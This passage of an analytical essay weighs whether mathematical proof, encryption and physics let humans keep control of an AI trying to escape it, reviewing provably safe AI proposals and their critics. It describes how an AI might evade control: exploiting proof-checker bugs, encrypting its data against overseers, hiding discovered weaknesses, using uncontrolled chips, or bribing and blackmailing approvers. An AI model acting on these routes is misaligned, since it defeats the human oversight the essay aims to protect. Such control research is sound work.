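# Do mathematics and physics favour human defenders over AI systems that try to escape control?

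## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One of its oldest disputes is whether people could keep directing, restricting and, if necessary, switching off an AI system far more intelligent than they are. Researchers usually call such a system a superintelligence, and use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for one that roughly matches people across most mental work. Alan Turing already thought in 1951 that thinking machines would surpass human abilities and at some stage take control.

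The terms "defender" and "attacker" come from computer security. Here, the defender is the people and institutions trying to keep an AI system under human control, along with whatever tools they use. The attacker is an AI system acting to escape or weaken that control. Both sides of the dispute accept that the attacker may be much more intelligent than the defender, but they disagree about how much that matters.

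The best-known argument that people could keep control anyway comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who runs Beneficial AI Research. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) starts from the premise that a system, however clever, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", a stricter standard than the kind of proof that persuades a judge. Omohundro, answering readers of the paper, called mathematical proof and the laws of physics the only two absolute guarantees people have.

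The practical proposal is to put those guarantees between an AI system and anything dangerous. Software would carry a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a stated rule (proof-carrying code), and secure hardware would block any action that broke the rule (a provable contract). People would have to trust the rule, the checker and the hardware, but they would not have to trust the AI that wrote the software or even understand its code.

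The other half of the argument is much less comforting. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Real computers have only finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find it. This seems right for an exactly stated property of an exactly described machine. It is less useful as a guide to what to build, because engineers often cannot tell whether a property has no proof or they have failed to find one, and because the property someone wrote down may not be the one they cared about.

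### Three readings

The idea that mathematics and physics favour the defender can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in strength:

1. *Impossibility*: some actions are impossible for any intelligence, however great.
2. *Cheaper defence*: stopping an attack costs less than carrying one out.
3. *Victory*: human defenders will in fact keep control.

Guarding a house shows that making some attacks impossible does not necessarily make defence cheaper than attack, and that cheaper defence does not guarantee safety. No burglar can walk through a brick wall, however clever they are. But the owner still has to think about every door and window, and the spare key at the neighbour's, while the burglar can pick whichever is easiest. Now suppose good bolts all round cost the owner 300 dollars, and getting past them costs a burglar 3,000 dollars in tools and time. The owner can still lose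 everything by putting off buying the bolts or leaving the back door open one evening. And if the painting in the hall is worth 50,000 dollars, the burglar will still be willing to pay the 3,000.

An asymmetry is a lasting difference of this kind between what a task costs the defender and what the opposing task costs the attacker. The offence-defence balance expresses that difference as a ratio. *You Don’t Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the cost of an attack with the cost of protecting oneself from it, so the ratio for the house with bolts is ten to one. The essay also lists the belief that there is *an* offence-defence balance as a common misconception, which is a good reason to look at particular fields before looking for one number that covers them all.

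Tegmark and Omohundro do point to an asymmetry, but it is between finding a proof and checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, while checking a finished one takes time roughly in proportion to its length. The program that checks whether each step is valid, called a proof checker, can be tiny. The one they cite for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of Python. This lets people use the work of an untrustworthy AI far cleverer than they are, provided that the AI writes only the code and the proof, never the checker. That is a real advantage for the defender, but it concerns the effort of finding and checking proofs. It has little bearing on how hard it is to attack a system in a way that bypasses the check.

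The outright defence of the cost reading comes from the AI researcher Richard Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*. He assumes that any given system has a large but finite number of attack routes, and that intelligence keeps getting cheaper. Covering every route used to be hopeless for most complex systems, but he argues that a defender can afford to close them all once intelligence is cheap enough.

Omohundro is more guarded about the present. In *Regulating AGI* (2025), he expects AGI to be powerful enough to eliminate software errors by proof, but he also cites a review which found that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and that reversing this would take a coordinated effort. He still made the general case for proof in a seminar talk, *Provable AI Safety* (2026). Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made a similar call in *AI: What If We Succeed?*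 for AI systems that are "provably beneficial", with formal mathematical guarantees.

Tegmark does not expect human defenders to win on the present course. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he said that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, and that if companies race to build it, AI will quite likely end up in charge. His remedy needs law as well as mathematics. He had already proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with at least quantitative safety bounds, much as drugs cannot be sold without figures for their side effects.

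### A door that opens only to a valid key

A small system shows most clearly what a proof can rule out. One example in Tegmark and Omohundro is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key. An electronic version would have a reader, a small controller and a bolt.

Somebody first has to write the specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must never do. Here it might be: whenever the bolt draws back, the reader has just received a code from the list of valid codes. (A door welded shut also satisfies that rule. This is why the full version has "if and only if", so that a valid code does open the door.)

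The world model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings to which the proof applies. In this example, the controller is either locked or unlocked. It starts locked and unlocks only when it receives a valid code, and the bolt draws back only at that step. The threat model is the stated list of what the attacker can do. Here, the attacker can present any codes, in any order, for as long as they like.

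A formal proof is a chain of logical steps, checkable by machine, from such assumptions to a conclusion. The proof for the door is short. Before any input, the bolt has not moved, so the rule holds. Suppose the rule has held through the first *n* inputs. Input *n* + 1 can draw the bolt only if it is a valid code, so the rule holds through *n* + 1 inputs as well. By induction, it holds for any number of inputs. The strong appeal of this approach is that the proof covers infinitely many sequences of codes without anyone having to imagine them, however clever the person at the reader is.

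Burglars could get through the door without contradicting the proof. They could force it with a crowbar, because the threat model didn't include crowbars and the world model included nothing else that could move the bolt. They could use a key stolen from a tenant, and the door would work as specified by opening to a valid key. They could also try codes at the reader until one worked, which the threat model allows, and the proof doesn't show that valid codes are hard to guess. Finally, the installed controller may differ from the one in the model, in which case the proof doesn't apply to the actual door.

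### Who objects, and to what

Critics object that a defence has to cover every action open to the attacker, including those nobody has thought of, and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. They add that asymmetries that hold in theory often fail in practice.

The worry about unforeseen actions comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard but easy to contain in the wider world, since the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board. A companion entry, *Rich domain*, ranks settings as richer the harder it is to search them or to place absolute bounds on what can happen there. Noughts and crosses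 played in the physical world is therefore richer than Go considered as pure logic.

A proof can answer a fair amount of this objection. It covers every possible move on the board or at the card reader, including moves nobody foresaw. The objection still applies fully to anything outside the world model.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024) that defenders can keep up for a while, but the surface they have to defend is infinite and "attackers only need to find one exploit". In ordinary cybersecurity, the victim gets a new password and moves on, but he argues that there is no second chance when the threat is to human survival.

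Yampolskiy and Socher disagree mainly about whether the list of attack routes is finite. If it is, and cheap intelligence can work through it, the defender eventually catches up, but no budget is large enough to cover an endless list. A proof can avoid this problem for the part of a system it covers, because it does not require checking the routes one at a time.

Yampolskiy also argues from impossibility, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Tegmark and Omohundro write that properly built hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could operate a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy applies the same analogy to their goal, and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concluded that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and in The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*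 (2026) he still argued that confining such a system only buys time.

The practical objection comes mainly from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified its onboard software, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the program, not the descent or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. On one analysis that Dickson cites, programming faults make up about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so flawless software would leave the other 80% unchanged. One reader replied that Dickson was attacking something much more ambitious than the actual proposals. That reply has some merit, because verifying a rule about which codes open a door requires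 far less scientific knowledge than verifying a rule against all harm.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, quite likes formal verification but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that people claim too much for it. There is a gap between the property people want and the specification, another between the specification and the working system, and another between that system and reality. Adding a world model does not close the last gap, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort directly into threat modelling, asking what people are worried about and why it would or would not happen.

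The critics still see value in proof. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* raises much the same problems, and adds that published security proofs sometimes contain plain errors. Yet it concludes, much as Tegmark and Omohundro do, that an advanced AI might work if somebody has proved it correct and definitely will not otherwise. The two camps also have similar views on whether humans would win. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, which is bleaker than Tegmark's forecast, though his is also pessimistic.

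### Eight cases

Encryption is the most promising example of defence being easier than attack. Encrypting a message takes very little computation, and decrypting it without the key seems to take more than anyone could carry out. But this rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in feasible time. Software that machines have proved correct helps show how reliable proofs are in practice and how much work they take to produce. Mathematics can also work against the defender. Some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly in every case, and it matters a great deal whether these include the questions a defender needs to answer about an AI system.

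Applying a proof to a physical object raises two problems. The first is that computer chips can depart from the design that was proved correct, as with the controller on the wall. The second is whether anyone can write a good specification and world model for a physical object at all. A mechanical lock and a DNA synthesiser are test cases for this, because the lock is about as simple as such objects get and the synthesiser is complex.

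Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, so this search is a natural place to measure an offence-defence balance and to see how much a single success matters. The 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents are relevant to victory because they concern defences that people were actually running. Energy, materials and computing power raise the question of impossibility again, in its physical form. No AI system can break a law of physics, however intelligent it is, but the limits may be too loose to help a defender much.

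A sensible defender would combine several of these protections and hope that if one fails, another holds. This works only if they fail independently. A shared cause, such as a faulty chip design that every proof checker relies on, can make several fail together. With this kind of correlated failure, five protections may be little better than one.

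## Encryption

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key, which is a string of bits (0s and 1s). The defender's advantage is greatest when an attacker has no better method than trying keys one by one.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search, while the user only has to generate one more random bit. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, encrypts each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Switching to the longer key therefore gives the user about 40% more work and the attacker about 3 × 10³⁸ times as many keys to search.

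Short keys do fall to plain searching. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under 250,000 dollars that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Someone testing a billion billion keys a second, roughly ten million times that machine's speed, could run through every 56-bit key in under a tenth of a second. Running through every 128-bit key would take them 11 trillion years. (On average the right key turns up halfway through, which only halves the figure.)

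All this assumes that somebody picked the key at random. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was "00000000". Eight digits allow 100 million combinations, but an attacker would probably try this one early.

### From Nash to Assange

The idea that nature favours encryption over codebreaking is older than most of the ciphers now in use. In a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency (NSA), the mathematician John Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length. If so, the contest between codemakers and skilled teams of codebreakers would end. Nash added that he could not prove the conjecture and did not expect anyone to.

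Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, gave the idea its best-known wording in the introduction to the book *Cypherpunks* (2012): "The universe believes in encryption." He explained that encrypting information is easier than decrypting it. He drew the political conclusion that ordinary people could keep secrets from the strongest state on earth, because force cannot solve a mathematical problem. This is very close to Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, which concerns a superintelligence instead of a superpower. Nash's version seems better because he called the idea a conjecture, and it is still unproven.

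### The energy a search would take

Physics sets a minimum energy for searching, at least for ordinary computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the memory loses some disorder (entropy), and the surroundings must gain at least as much. The minimum heat is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

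Suppose an attacker erases only one bit for each key it tries. This assumption greatly favours the attacker, since a real trial takes thousands of operations and today's chips use far more than the minimum energy for each.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time at 10¹⁸ keys a second | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.07 seconds | 0.0002 joules |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹³ years | 10¹⁸ joules |
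| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵¹ years | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules |

Under Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for a 128-bit key search is about 1% of the roughly 10²⁰ joules of electricity the world uses each year. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost about 27 billion dollars, which a rich country could pay. The limit alone therefore doesn't rule out the search, which is infeasible because real machines use far more energy than the minimum.

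With a 256-bit key there is no such doubt. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would need its entire output for about 3 × 10²² years. The Sun will shine for only about 10¹⁰ years in total, so the attacker would need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. The defender needs only 40% more computing to use the longer key.

### Ways round the limit

An attacker could start by cooling the computer, because the minimum energy per erasure is proportional to temperature. A machine at the temperature of deep space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, would need about 110 times less energy per erasure than one at room temperature. Adding seven bits to the key would cancel that saving.

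Reversible computing is a bigger gap in the argument. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in steps that can be run backwards, with almost no erasing. In principle, the energy per step can then be as small as one likes if the machine runs slowly enough. The energy column of the table is therefore not a strict bound, but the time column still applies, and a reversible machine would probably take even longer.

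Quantum computers could reduce the number of steps needed to find a key. Lov Grover found in 1996 that a quantum computer can search 2ⁿ possibilities in roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, so a 128-bit key would offer only about 2⁶⁴ steps of protection. Doubling the key length to 256 bits raises this to about 2¹²⁸ steps. Other researchers soon proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better when the only way to learn about a key is to try it.

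The whole argument can fail on that last condition, because an attacker who finds a mathematical shortcut does not have to search through the keys. For example, people easily solve newspaper puzzles in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, partly by noticing that the most common symbol is probably E. Yet there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ways to scramble the alphabet, or about 4 × 10²⁶. That is roughly the number of possible 88-bit keys, and far more than the number for the 56-bit cipher that took a purpose-built machine to break.

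The energy argument limits brute-force attacks, but a superintelligent attacker is worrying mainly because it might not need brute force. Calculating how much energy brute force would take doesn't establish whether there is a shortcut.

### A cipher with no shortcut

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof that one kind of encryption, the one-time pad, keeps a message secret even from an attacker with unlimited time and computing power. The sender adds a random key to the message, letter by letter, and never uses that key again.

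Letters can be added by counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z as 25, starting again from A after Z. Suppose the message is YES and the random key is MVE. Adding them letter by letter gives KZW. An attacker who intercepts KZW can try all 17,576 three-letter keys, and the key MVE will give back YES. But the key XZY gives NAY, and every other three-letter string also turns up exactly once. Since all the keys were equally likely, an attacker, however intelligent, can learn nothing about the message from KZW except its length.

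The one-time pad is the clearest case of mathematics making an attack impossible, but only if the key is truly random, kept secret and used once. During the Second World War, a Soviet supplier printed some pages of key twice, which later helped American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

The larger problem is delivering the key safely. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message, so a 5-gigabyte film needs a 5-gigabyte key. AES needs only a 256-bit key, but it does not give perfect secrecy. Once an ordinary English message is much longer than a hundred letters, almost certainly only one key turns the ciphertext into sensible English. The intercepted ciphertext then determines the message, and the only protection left is the difficulty of working it out.

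For very short messages, a defender can have the stronger guarantee. The proof about the electronic door did not settle whether an attacker could guess a valid code. If the codes are random 128-bit strings, a machine making a billion guesses a second for a century has about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a given code, and no cleverer way of guessing would improve the odds. People could authenticate a shutdown order in the same way, using a list of secret codes and each code only once. This would not rely on unproved mathematics, but they would have to keep the list secret at both ends.

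### Why nobody has proved the rest

Everyday ciphers depend on assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve, and the most basic is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. More exactly, a fast procedure can compute *f*(*x*) from any input *x*, but any fast procedure given *f*(*x*) for a random *x* has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. A laptop does this instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

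A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ, which people have been trying to do since 1971. Whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A computer can quickly check a proposed input to a one-way function *f* by computing *f* and comparing the result with the given output. If P equalled NP, it could also find such an input quickly, so *f* would not be one-way.

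Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough. P could differ from NP because a few rare cases of some problem are very hard, while nearly all cases are easy. A cipher needs keys that are hard to find nearly every time. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another obstacle. A large family of methods for proving problems hard would, if they worked, also supply a fast test for telling the output of good ciphers from random noise. If strong ciphers exist, there is no such test, so those methods can't prove that they exist. The AI systems that settled many old mathematical problems in 2026 have not proved that one-way functions exist either.

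When cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure", they usually mean they have proved that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem that people believe to be hard. Machines can check these proofs, but the scheme's security still depends on the well-studied but unproven assumption that the problem is hard.

The same condition applies to part of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. Their provable contracts, the secure hardware that blocks forbidden actions, can work by checking cryptographic signatures. A digital signature uses a private key to mark a message and a public key that lets anyone check the mark. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try possible signatures until one passed the check, so the most anyone can hope to prove is that forging one takes too much computation. Forgery is therefore impractical if the assumption is right, rather than provably impossible,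 and this part of the proposal belongs to the cheaper-defence reading.

Public-key systems also gain the least security from each added key bit. They need a mathematical problem with enough structure to link the public and private keys, and an attacker can use that structure too. RSA, the classic system based on multiplying primes, needs a 3,072-bit key to be about as strong as AES with a 128-bit key, and a 15,360-bit key to match AES with a 256-bit key. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. Pimpale (September 2026) wrote in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" which AI might break.

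### What AI found in 2026

AI has already helped researchers find shortcuts for attacking cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES with fewer rounds than the versions people use. Neither attack affected any system in operation.

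The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES speed-up. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtle speed-up like the one for AES can't be checked this way. A machine-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

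HAWK is one of a new generation of post-quantum cryptographic schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Moving to these schemes was supposed to take years. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, the US standards institute NIST in October set 2035 as the last year for the older public-key methods, with earlier milestones for federal use.

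That timetable looked out of date within weeks. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, but called for a faster upgrade. The next day NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up the transition aggressively. Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST also promised a stricter timetable soon but named no algorithms.

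In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also decided to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, when the change had been several years away.

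How bad this is depends partly on what "broken" means. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the flaw against a real system. For example, a shortcut that saved 8 bits' worth of work on a 128-bit key would count as a break, but an attacker testing a billion billion keys a second would still need about 40 billion years. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would be much more serious than the 8-bit shortcut.

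VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it. The NSA was considering security clearances for such research and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, limits on what commercial users of AI could do. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause. The public accounts conflict, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

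*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that, on present evidence, the mathematical foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure to give people time to fix things, but opposes slowing legitimate research. She argues that a slowdown won't stop adversaries, because nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories. Her company sells encryption products, as the article discloses. She also hopes AI will help establish fundamental limits on what it takes to break a cipher, which is the kind of result defenders most lack.

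Goldwasser seems right that the main reason to trust a cipher is that people have tried and failed to break it. This is weaker evidence than a proof, though, and its strength depends on who has tried. Thirty years of failure by human mathematicians is fairly good evidence of what human mathematicians can do, but weaker evidence of what an attacker far better at mathematics could do. Schneier was surprised by the government's advice for a related reason. He would have expected the post-quantum algorithms to be more vulnerable to AI because they are newer and people have studied them much less.

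The 2026 findings show how a shortcut changes the work each side must do, although trying every key is as hard as before. An attacker has to discover the shortcut only once and can then use it against everyone who relied on the same assumption, while defenders have to replace their systems one by one. Soghoian compares the likely rush to the Y2K upgrade of computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. New ciphers also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A medical record that has to stay private for fifty years therefore needs a cipher that new mathematics won't break in that time.

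Defenders can reduce this risk with fairly little effort by encrypting with two ciphers based on unrelated problems, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also build systems in which ciphers are easy to swap. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility, more than faith in any single algorithm, the real measure of readiness. But swapping ciphers only helps if defenders learn of a weakness in time. In 2026 they did, because the researchers using the models reported what they found. An AI system trying to escape control would have a strong reason to keep such a discovery secret.

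### Secrecy for whoever is hiding

Even if all the assumptions are true, encryption favours human defenders only when they are the ones keeping secrets, as they often are. They want to stop thieves from reading the files that make up a powerful AI model, and to verify that orders to machines come from authorised people. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it progress on safety to keep AI systems from reading people's encrypted secrets.

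But human overseers also need to read what an AI system stores and sends. If the system has encrypted that data with a key they don't have, they are the codebreakers, and they need the three trillion Suns. Assange liked encryption because it defeats a more powerful overseer, in his case the state. In cryptography the "defender" is the party with the secret, and the arithmetic is the same whoever that is.

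Human overseers may control the computer the AI runs on, an advantage that codebreakers usually lack. Encryption protects a message in transit but not on the machine where someone writes or reads it, and whoever runs that machine can inspect its memory or refuse to pass on anything unreadable. This advantage comes from controlling the hardware, so it disappears if the AI gets the use of a computer that the overseers don't control.

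In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers assume, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it that no feasible test will detect. Overseers rely on the hardness of such problems to protect their own secrets, but it may also prevent them from finding secrets hidden in a model.

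## Software proved correct by machine

Encryption protects the defender only if breaking it would take the attacker too long. A formal proof can give stronger protection, because an attacker trying to pass off an unsafe program as safe would need a valid proof of a false statement, and no such proof exists. This is the strongest point in Tegmark and Omohundro's favour, and it holds for any attacker, however intelligent, provided that the axioms don't contradict each other and the proof checker has no bugs.

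### Finding a proof and checking one

Each step of a formal proof must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. If ten moves are available at every step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible derivations of fifty steps, far too many to search blindly. Checking a finished derivation means checking only its fifty steps. Adding one more step makes the search ten times longer and the check 2% longer.

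Good provers narrow their search by splitting a theorem into smaller ones. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a split into two replaces one search through 2²ⁿ candidates with two searches through 2ⁿ each. For *n* = 40, that is about two trillion candidates instead of 10²⁴. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a large-scale example. In 11 days the company's model Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians took months to verify it.

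The defender needs proofs to be easy to check, so that a simple program can vet a much cleverer AI's work, but doesn't need them to be hard to find. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly find any reasonably short proof. Everyday encryption would fail, but proving software safe would become much easier, and false statements would still have no valid proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they write. An AI can still refuse to supply a proof.

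Most of the large projects of 2026 used Lean or Rocq, whose checkers are less reassuring than the 300-line Python checker for Metamath. They are far bigger, and they also carry out calculations that the written proof leaves out, so checking time is not simply proportional to the proof's length. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found, on average, one critical bug a year in Coq, as Rocq was then called. A hostile AI would look for a bug that lets a false proof through, whereas an honest mathematician is unlikely to hit one by accident. One remedy that takes fairly little effort is to run every proof through several checkers written by different people.

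People must also check that the file proves what they think it proves. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, warns that a file can compile without proving the intended statement, for example because it adds an axiom of its own. AXLE's strict checking tool allows only three standard axioms.

### From proof to a device that stays off

George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for people who receive programs from strangers. The recipient sets a rule, and the sender supplies a program and a proof that it obeys the rule.

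Suppose a program receives a number *i* and returns record *i* from a list of 100, under the rule that it must never read anything outside the list. The recipient's software uses the code to work out the statement to be proved, which is that *i* is a whole number from 1 to 100 whenever the program reaches the reading step. If the program first tests *i* and stops when it is out of range, the proof takes a couple of lines. If the programmer forgot the test, the statement is false for *i* = 101 and no proof exists. If somebody altered the program on the way, the software works out a new statement, and the old proof will probably not prove it. If it does, the altered program obeys the rule too.

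Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this to almost everything a powerful AI produces. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of it, but people would stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

In the end, people would generally run ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to prove much about. An AI would have to express what it had learned as code, or a second AI would have to extract that knowledge by studying the first one's network. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent an AI is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can express this way. He says cats can't write code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. Converting knowledge to code is the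 most speculative part of the scheme. Nobody has turned a leading language model into ordinary verified code, and much of what makes these models useful, such as making sense of a badly worded request, has no exact specification that code could be proved to meet.

The next layer is hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. An AI could not escape this check by copying itself to another data centre, as long as the chips there enforced it too. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard that binds every maker of powerful chips, because an AI could otherwise run on chips from one large factory outside the agreement.

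Provable contracts apply at the moment of action. For example, when an AI proposes that a laboratory machine make something, secure hardware in the machine checks the accompanying signature or proof against the contract's rules before switching anything on. Other contracts govern how people may change the rules, for instance by a vote. If sensors detect tampering, the device deletes its cryptographic keys.

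Omohundro prefers this to having a person approve each action, because people are slow and an AI could bribe or blackmail them. He wants people to define the rules in advance, as they do with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically when fixed conditions are met. Smart contracts are a mixed precedent, because mistakes in them have cost users money, and many organisations now pay for formal verification as a result.

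Blocking an action must also be safe. A DNA synthesiser can stay off if it receives no valid proof, but an aircraft can't shut down in flight, so it needs a fallback that somebody has proved safe without the AI's cooperation. Every layer also depends on the chip that does the checking, which can have faults.

### Must an unproved system be breakable?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof is enough, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. In logic, a model of a set of axioms is any structure in which they are all true. The theorem guarantees that if a safety property can't be proved from the axioms, some model of them violates it, but it doesn't guarantee that this model is the actual machine.

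Suppose a door controller counts 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. It treats each number as a coded text, and opens the door if the text is a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that 0 = 1. If those axioms are consistent, the door stays shut forever. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the door stays shut either. By the completeness theorem, there is then a model of the axioms in which the door opens at an extra "number" larger than all the ordinary ones. A real controller only ever reaches ordinary numbers, so no attacker can violate the safety property, even though these axioms can't prove it.

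Tegmark and Omohundro note that real computers have only finitely many states. With that restriction the argument works, and it no longer needs the completeness theorem. Given a full description of a finite machine, one could list every state it can reach from the start under any input. If the list contains no unsafe state, it proves that the machine is safe; otherwise, the inputs that lead to an unsafe state are an attack.

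But nobody could write the list, because a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power 8.6 billion possible states. That number has 2.6 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits. Engineers need a short proof, like the induction that covered every sequence of codes at the electronic door, but there may not be one in the proof system they are using. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that this can happen even with a statement that sounds trivial: *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have a hole to themselves if there are only *n* holes. The shortest proof in resolution, a method behind many automatic provers, grows exponentially with *n*. Stronger systems have short proofs of it, but most logicians expect every system to have some hard cases.

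An attack can also exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, the property "nobody opens this door without having been told the code" is false for a door with a random 128-bit code, because a lucky guess would open it. The property therefore can't be proved, yet the door is secure in practice, since even a century of rapid guessing would almost certainly fail. Tegmark and Omohundro reasonably write in one passage that powerful AI systems "may well find" the way to violate an unproved property, but elsewhere they call it "very likely" that malicious ones will find and exploit the vulnerabilities. That may be true of much of today's software, but the lack of a proof isn't enough to establish it.

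The description of the machine may also be incomplete or wrong. If it leaves out a helpful fact, such as the longest message the network card can deliver, engineers may waste time on a proof they can't complete, even though the real machine is safe. Including something false is much worse, because engineers may then prove that an unsafe machine is safe.

The argument still gives people who expect a very intelligent attacker good reason to build systems simple enough to prove things about, and to worry when they can't find a proof. But it doesn't show that a missing proof means there is a hole which a clever AI will find.

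### From seL4 to Signal

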